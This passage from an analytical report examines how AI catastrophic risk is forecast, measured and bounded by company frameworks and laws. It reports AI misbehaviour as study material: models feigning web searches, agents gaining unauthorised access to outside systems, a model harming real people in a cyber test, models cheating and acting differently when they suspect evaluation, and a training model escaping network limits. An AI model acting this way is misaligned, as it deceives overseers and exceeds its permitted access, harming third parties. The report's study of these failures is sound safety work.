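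But a bot with a minimum of 1% gives the same answer for risks of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Its developer has accepted this in exchange for a better average score. Stretching and capping can also work against each other. When a is 1.73, stretching turns a model's forecast of 5% into 0.6%, and the minimum then raises it to 1%. For very unlikely events, the number a bot submits may depend more on its developer's settings than on the model's own forecast.

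### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of AI forecasts of catastrophic risks. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the system runs every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The institute selects the highest-scoring models on an index of general ability, at most one from each model family, and publishes the median of their answers.

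A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 10 September the language models' median forecast for a catastrophe with AI as its immediate cause was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), while the human experts on the LEAP panel gave 2%.

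We can calculate the yearly risk that these figures imply. Between the first anniversary of the forecast and the end of 2030, the total risk grows by 0.46 percentage points in about 3.3 years, or 0.14% a year. For longer periods, the calculation has to allow for the chance that the catastrophe has already happened. If the total risk is P₁ at the start and P₂ after another n years, the yearly risk in between is

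1 − ((1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁))^(1/n).

The last column of the table applies the same formula to the dashboard's forecasts for a catastrophe from any cause, which are 0.04%, 1.1%, 8.5% and 19%.

| Period | Yearly risk of an AI-caused catastrophe | Yearly risk of any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.32% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.29% | 0.39% |
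| 2051–2100 | 0.14% | 0.24% |

The yearly risk from AI jumps by a factor of about 14 after the first year. A published figure of 0.01% is rounded and could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the factor could be as low as 9 or as high as 28.

The forecasts are consistent with the rules of probability, which require only that the total risk never falls as the period gets longer. They also fit a believable scenario in which AI systems become more dangerous each year. If the yearly risk started at 0.01% and nearly tripled every year, the total would reach 0.47% by the end of 2030. The risk in 2030 itself would be about 0.3%, close to the average for the following twenty years. To match the forecasts, the yearly risk would then have to stop growing, perhaps because people had learned to control the systems.

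The forecasts for other catastrophes make this story less convincing. Subtracting the AI figures from the totals leaves a risk of 0.03% in the first year and about 0.18% a year from then to the end of 2030. Most of this risk should come from dangers such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, and it is hard to see why these would become six times as likely after September 2027. There may be good reasons for part of the increase. A war or pandemic that starts next summer might not kill 10% of humanity before the 12 months are over, and AI could contribute to a disaster without being its immediate cause. Subtracting one median from another is also only approximate. Still, the models' forecasts for the next 12 months are probably just a number that means "tiny", while their forecasts for longer periods come from more detailed reasoning about the risk.

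If so, the 0.01% is not a reliable estimate of the risk over the next year. Spreading the 6% for 2050 evenly over the years gives about 0.25% a year, or 1 in 400. The dashboard therefore supports both a risk near one in ten thousand and a risk 25 times as high for the same 12 months, depending on whether the danger is expected to grow. Asking the models for the risk in each year, and checking that the answers add up to their totals, would show how much of the jump their yearly estimates account for.

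The median also depends on which models are included. With four forecasts, it is the average of the middle two. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with a new model that gave 1.5% for 2050 would lower the median from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%, even though nothing in the world had changed. By comparison, when each model assumed that AI abilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of only 1.42.

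The Forecasting Research Institute cites the parity on ForecastBench as a reason to trust such forecasts, treating it as some evidence that AI systems may now be the best forecasters available. That is a fair argument for forecasts of ordinary events, but it gives little support to a figure of 0.01%.

### When many models agree

Asking more models may not help much, because they learn from similar texts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, their median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

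The models' agreement is less impressive because they don't seem to have reached it independently. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. The models could use as many decimal places as they needed, so the format allowed very small answers. Yet even the bottom of their range, 3.5%, is about nine times the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. Kauk's question was broader, since it had no deadline and included the loss of human power. Even so, the models' answers hardly include a view that many skilled human forecasters held in 2022.

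More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures. The typical answer rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that models read) to 13.2% for those priced at $16. The higher figures may come from a better understanding of the danger or from absorbing more of the published debate about it. Kauk suggests testing this by training models without the published estimates.

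### Turning words into numbers

Risks are often described to models in words rather than numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, including "very unlikely", "possible" and "almost certain". The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave higher probabilities than people for most of them, including "unlikely" and "improbable".

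For small risks, the answer format matters more than this bias. The models had to answer with a whole number from 0 to 100, so the lowest answer above zero was 1%, a hundred times a risk of one in ten thousand. The researchers also tested whether models could turn a number into a phrase and back, but drew the numbers evenly from the whole scale, so hardly any would have been near 1%.

Words convey small risks poorly even if everyone interprets them the same way. An engineer might reasonably describe both a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk as "very unlikely". A model given only those words can't tell the two risks apart, so a summary that replaces numbers with words can erase the difference before any forecasting begins.

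### Models as members of an expert panel

Engineers need probabilities for the separate steps of an accident, and some must come from expert judgement. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran the Delphi method with copies of a language model instead of experts. They gave each copy a different role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. In the full procedure, another copy summarises the arguments before the others revise their answers.

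To check the estimates against known results, the researchers showed panels how often AI agents had succeeded at computer security tasks, left out one success rate, and asked the panels to predict it. Predictions from two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. On a separate question about how much AI would help people write malware, two panels of human experts differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of those panels by only 5.0.

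An average error of about five points is good for a success rate of 40% but far too large for telling 1% from 0.01%. The calibration test had the same limit, because it sorted predictions into ten equal ranges, and the lowest ran from 0% to 10%. The method is better suited to estimating the inputs of a fault tree, but even there, errors can multiply. In the chemical plant with two backup generators, putting each generator's chance of failure at 10% instead of 5% would raise the calculated risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500.

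One clear advantage of model panels is that researchers can question them again at almost no cost. In a study of ransomware, the panels gave much lower figures than human experts for the size of a ransom payment. The models' written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the typical payment by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question was about the payments that victims do make. With a clearer question, the estimates from GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. Researchers could easily miss a misunderstanding like this in a human panel that was no longer available to question.

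The panels were worse at showing how uncertain they were. Panel members' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Giving copies of one model different roles also added little variety. In the ransomware study, their answers differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by only 0.5 after they read the summary, while different models in the same role still differed by 4.4 points. When the panels estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2300, one model's median under strong warming was 2.6 times the other's.

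Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend using the disagreement between models, rather than the spread within one panel, as a sign of uncertainty. For the Automated AI Risk Outlook, this would mean giving the 2050 range of 1.5% to 7.5% at least as much attention as the median of 6%. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because all four models may have learned from the same published estimates.

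## Can rare failures of an AI system be measured instead of judged?

Developers can run a language model as often as they can afford, so they can find out whether it gives harmful answers 1% or 0.01% of the time by counting those answers.

The table applies when a developer tests a new model on tasks that represent its future use and each run is independent of the others.

| | True failure rate 1% | True failure rate 0.01% |
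|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 1,000 runs | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no failures in 1,000 runs | 0.004% | 90% |
| Expected failures in 100,000 runs | 1,000 | 10 |
| Usual range in 100,000 runs | 940 to 1,060 | 4 to 17 |
| Expected failures in a million uses | 10,000 | 100 |

A thousand runs are enough to tell a one percent failure rate from a one in ten thousand rate, but not to confirm the lower one. By the rule of three, a model with no failures in 1,000 runs could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. With no failures in 100,000 runs, the upper bound falls to 0.003%, or 30 failures in a million uses.

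Counting failures doesn't work when they are so rare that a test is unlikely to include even one. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the count is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has checked how well such counts predict failures after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers. After the new model's release, the same grader looked for them in the model's real conversations.

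The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. If OpenAI had set a limit of 0.01% for this behaviour, or 10 cases per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and failed afterwards.

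Overall, the method did not clearly beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it gave the better prediction for eight of the 11 rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

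In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that have not yet appeared in any test. Their method relies on the variation in a model's answers to the same query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each request once. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

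Jones and colleagues call the share of answers to a query that show a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every query in a test set and keep the ten highest values. They then convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending this line gives the score that one query in 100,000, for example, should reach. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that Taleb prefers for extreme risks. It is an assumption about the riskiest queries, and it does not hold for every distribution.

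In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1% and the tenth riskiest has one of 0.01%, so about one query in 1,000 reaches 1% and one in 100 reaches 0.01%. The two queries' scores are −1.53 and −2.22, a difference of 0.69. The line adds 0.69 to the score each time the number of queries grows tenfold, which is the same as taking the square root of the probability.

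| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 1% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 10% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 32% (forecast) |

If the developer had collected only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, it would have had about a 98% chance of seeing no failures. Yet according to the forecast, at least one of the next 100,000 users will probably send a query that fails a third of the time.

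Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the sampled queries, were too low 72% of the time.

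The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method was better at forecasting how many queries would exceed a set level of risk, with a typical error of a factor of six or seven. Most forecasts could therefore separate a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, but a developer with only one forecast can't know whether it is one of the bad ones.

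Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because that takes much less computation than collecting thousands of full answers. The method also forecast accurately in a smaller experiment with full answers. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set, while companies may have to extrapolate from thousands of queries to billions.

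A later test was less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

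They show that this can happen when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set. The line then describes only the common kinds, much as a fault tree covers only the causes that engineers thought of. To address this, they train the model until its riskiest answers follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But developers would have to decide in advance which behaviour to measure, so the training offers little protection against a kind of failure nobody has considered.

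### Making failures more common

Another approach, importance sampling, makes failures more frequent and then corrects for the increase. Researchers collect answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of those answers is a thousand times less likely under the original. Fifty harmful answers in 500 runs then count as 0.05 failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of 0.01% for the original. Running the original 500 times would probably have produced no failures.

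Angell and colleagues found that such estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers per query and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But those counts cannot confirm estimates far below 0.01%. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings and a reliable way to recognise harmful answers.

A different method, splitting, reaches a rare event in steps. To find out how often a model writes extremely long answers, researchers can start with random prompts, keep the 10% that produce the longest answers, generate similar prompts and repeat. After four rounds, they reach a length that only 0.01% of the original prompts would produce. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method on 12 models, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their results depended heavily on how they generated the prompts,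 and they warn against treating these results as failure rates in real use.

For even rarer outputs, researchers have mostly worked with tiny models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the output often found none and gave an estimate of zero. The strongest earlier alternative tended to overestimate, which may be the safer error when a missed failure would be catastrophic.

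### Why real use can differ

All these methods measure how a model behaves on a particular set of inputs. For calculator hacking, most of the 21-fold error came from differences between OpenAI's test software and its real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. With a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This helps outside researchers, who can't see a company's private data. But it is weak evidence about a model with new tools, which people may use in ways that no old conversation contains.

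Test runs may also share causes. If a model always fails on one task in 2,000 and never on the others, its failure rate is 0.05%. A developer who runs 1,000 different tasks 100 times each has a 61% chance of including no such task, and would then see no failures in 100,000 runs. Treating the runs as independent would give an upper bound of 0.003%, about one seventeenth of the true rate, because the test amounts to only 1,000 trials for this kind of failure.

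Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents with a shared cause, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 records of tests where Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, mainly because the second search included so many records where an incident was unlikely. Neither rate predicts what would happen after a different mistake.

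Some users look for failures on purpose. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. At 0.01%, the same chance takes 10,000 attempts, which is still possible, especially with software. People can also change their wording. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat any safeguard. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rephrasing. An average over ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent person can get.

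### Models that suspect a test

A larger test does not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

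A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. For its report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had influenced a choice. It found them in 43% of the records from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

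A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a test of behaviour. The line reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. It made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

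Suppose a model fails 0.01% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the measured rate will be about 0.05%, which is 20 times too low for real use. Measuring only the other 4% of runs could correct the error, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and the runs in which it suspects nothing may involve easier or more ordinary tasks.

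A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is in a test. In July 2026, Mythos 5 acted against real people outside the exercise during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model believed its targets were simulated. That seems right, because a model could make the same mistake in real use.

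More realistic tests should make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations. For tests that replay real conversations, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Simulating an agent's work is harder because the simulated tools have to respond believably. When GPT-5.4 compared real runs with runs from an improved simulator, it picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A newer model may detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

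### From failures to catastrophes

Even a perfectly measured failure rate does not give the probability of a catastrophe, because a failure can happen without causing one. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) calls the incident serious but reports that it caused no real-world harm.

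The risk of a catastrophe depends on how many failures occur and how often one leads to a catastrophe. If people use a model a billion times a year and it fails 0.01% of the time, there will be 100,000 failures a year. If one failure in 10 million leads to a catastrophe, the risk is about 1% a year. If one in a billion does, the risk is 0.01% a year. Two people can agree on the measured failure rate and still disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred. More runs of the model would not settle their disagreement, because it is about whether anyone notices a failure in time, whether other safeguards hold, and whether many copies of the model fail at once.

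## What limits do AI safety frameworks and laws set?

An estimate of risk can settle whether to release an AI model only if someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. One way to do this is to set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the estimated probability of a harm of a stated size. If the limit is 0.1% a year, a company may release a model with an annual risk of 0.01% but not one with an annual risk of 1%. AI companies and lawmakers have mostly avoided such limits and rely instead on capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do.

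### Setting one limit with the help of the other

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold for cybercrime, under which the chance that criminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold for the same danger might require extra safeguards once a model can break into well-protected computers without human help. Testers can test for this ability by giving the model such tasks, without having to estimate how many criminals will try, how many will succeed or how much damage they will do.

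The European Union's AI Act uses an even simpler measure, the amount of computation that goes into training. Developers face stricter rules for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Koessler and her co-authors think this measure is useful only for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

Capability thresholds are easier to check than risk thresholds, but they leave the accepted risk unstated. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards once its model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. The remaining yearly risk of an attack could be 1% or 0.01%, depending on how many people try and how well the safeguards work.

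Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or government first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then map how a model could lead to harm, and work out which abilities would push the risk over that limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, which the company mainly uses to make its decisions. It can also compare risk estimates directly with the limit, but only as one consideration among several until the estimates become more reliable.

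If a limit is set in advance, a company can't spend a fortune on a model and then decide that whatever risk it poses is fine. A risk threshold also leaves the company free to replace a safeguard with a better one. The main objection is that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate. Koessler and her co-authors add that a company has a reason to produce low estimates if it must stay below a limit. The Shuttle's managers had a similar reason when they put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000.

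Limits on an increase in risk are also hard to verify. A rise of 0.01 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.01% but barely changes a risk of 1%. Analysts who cannot tell which of the two they started from will struggle to show that a model has added less than 0.01 percentage points.

### Numerical limits in other industries

Regulators of nuclear power, shipping, aviation and spaceflight all require or recommend specific risk thresholds. According to Koessler and her co-authors, regulators very rarely express such thresholds in words alone. The table compares some numerical limits, including the two flood limits from the start of this report.

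| What the limit covers | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Flood, for US flood insurance | 1% | Per year |
| Flood in Central Holland, until 2017 | 0.01% | Per year |
| Damage to a reactor core, US goal | 0.01% | Per reactor-year |
| Death of a member of the public from a British nuclear plant: unacceptable above | 0.01% | Per plant-year |
| The same: broadly acceptable below | 0.0001% | Per plant-year |
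| Failure that prevents a US airliner from flying on and landing safely | 0.0000001% | Per flight-hour |

By these standards, 1% a year is a very high risk of disaster. Only the American flood insurance rules use that figure. Several regulators have set limits of 0.01% a year, but for very different harms. In Britain, 0.01% a year is the highest risk that one person should have to bear from a nuclear plant, and operators must reduce even smaller risks where they reasonably can.

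The limit for airliners looks far stricter than the others in large part because it applies to each hour of flight and to each kind of failure. If a fleet flies 100,000 hours a year and one kind of failure is exactly at the limit, the yearly chance of that failure is 0.01%. Aircraft designers have traditionally assumed about a hundred such kinds of failure. If all of them are at the limit, the fleet has a 1% chance each year of at least one such failure.

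AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour. A limit could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If companies release a hundred models a year and each one adds a separate 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the total risk that year is about 1%. To keep the total from rising, regulators would need to tighten a per-model limit as the number of models grows, or set a limit for the industry and find a way to divide it among companies.

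Limits on the risk to one person are also poorly suited to catastrophes. Suppose AI has a 0.01% chance each year of killing a tenth of the world's people, with everyone equally exposed. Each person's yearly risk is then 1 in 100,000, a tenth of Britain's upper limit for a nuclear plant, but the expected toll is still over 80,000 deaths a year worldwide. If the yearly chance is 1%, each person's risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, and the expected toll is over 8 million deaths a year. Neither calculation includes the extra weight people give to disasters that kill many at once, which the Dutch committee on flood defences wanted its limits to reflect.

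### Anthropic

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe AI risks would be intolerable. The agreement let them define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors, and the largest developers have mainly used capabilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the abilities that call for stronger protection, such as significantly helping people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model can do this make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The overall aim is to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low".

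None of these words has a numerical definition. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack from 0.01% to 0.1%, the attack becomes ten times as likely, but the chance rises by only 0.09 percentage points. Two reviewers could agree on both estimates but disagree about whether the increase is significant.

Anthropic uses numbers to define when AI has automated its own development. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. These numbers describe abilities and the pace of research, not the chance of harm, and applying them still requires judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more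 subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic's policy used to contain a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

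It therefore matters whose risk an estimate covers. Suppose the total risk from all AI companies is 1% a year, and would be 0.99% if one company stopped. That company could truthfully say that it adds 0.01 percentage points to an existing risk, or that it takes part in an activity with a 1% risk. If all the companies used the smaller figure, each might stay within a limit of 0.01 points while the total remained at 1%. Anthropic promises to say so when it thinks a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If comparison with other companies plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must approve the report justifying the decision.

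Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its own specialists write them, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. A report has to cover the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. When Anthropic introduced the reports, it described them as quantifying risk across all its released models, but its policy does not require a probability.

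Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their disagreements. Reviewers could catch a flawed argument, but they might disagree about what counts as low risk.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

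OpenAI applied the Critical threshold in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in its coming model Astra. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had them. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding called for stronger safeguards, however likely anyone was to use Astra for a serious attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

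OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, comes closer to setting a risk threshold. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and does not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". But the framework gives no number for an acceptable level. Its three tiers for each danger describe a model's abilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat.

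OpenAI handles some of the uncertainty by treating a model as past a capability threshold when it can't rule this out. This rule is cautious about what the model can do, but it gives little information about how much risk remains once safeguards are in place.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says its wider assessments include an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for some dangers.

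xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did set numerical limits in its framework of August 2025, but they apply to the model's answers. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A limit like this is easy to check by counting. However, it is not a limit on the risk of harm, and a persistent user may get an answer simply by asking again.

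### Safety cases

Capability thresholds determine when a company needs to show that a model is safe, and a safety case is one way to show it. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a later paper by Koessler, Schuett, Anderljung and two colleagues, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies already write them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly describes a defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context. Someone still has to decide what "safe enough" or "acceptably safe" means. In industries with numerical limits, a safety case can include a calculation that the risk is below the limit.

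In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It thinks they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because AI systems become more complex in new ways as they grow more capable.

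OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains the safeguards such an argument would rely on. OpenAI reviews a model's safety before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes four layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, restricts what it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors its behaviour so people can step in. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, the company can stop training or hold back a release.

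If four layers each failed to stop a particular dangerous action 10% of the time, and their failures were independent, all four would fail together 0.01% of the time. But if there is also a 1% chance that a model learns to deceive its trainers and get around the other three layers, the total risk is about 1%. A developer who claims the lower figure in a safety case would have to show that one capable model cannot defeat all the layers at once, much as a reactor's designers have to show that one flood cannot disable every generator.

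OpenAI's incidents provide a little evidence on how well the layers work. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that won't help much if most of the delay comes from people deciding whether to give the order. One incident is also far too little to estimate how often the monitoring fails, especially since an incident that nobody noticed would not be in the record.

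### Laws in California, New York and Europe

GovAI describes companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and the RAISE Act will do so from January 2027.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the size of the harm. OpenAI follows this definition and covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. The law also counts serious injuries. It uses the word "material" instead of a probability, so it's unclear whether a 0.01% risk of more than 50 deaths qualifies. Developers have to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but they choose those thresholds themselves.

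Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms than the law does, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it handles the legal definitions in separate documents. A 1% limit would therefore mean very different things under the company's policy and under the law.

The LEAP panel estimated a roughly 15% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which comes to about 3% a year. SB 53's definition of a catastrophe includes smaller financial losses, so the chance of one under the law should be higher. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%, or about 0.07% a year. If the panel is right, the AI industry already exceeds a yearly limit of 1% for the smaller disaster. For the larger one, it would meet a limit of 1% but not one of 0.01%.

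European rules mention probability but set no limit on it. The EU AI Act requires measures against the risks of the most capable general-purpose models to be proportionate, taking into account how severe and probable the risks are. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to define risk tiers based on capabilities. OpenAI's tiers are its response to this requirement. Companies may also add risk estimates, and they decide what level of risk is acceptable and must justify that decision.

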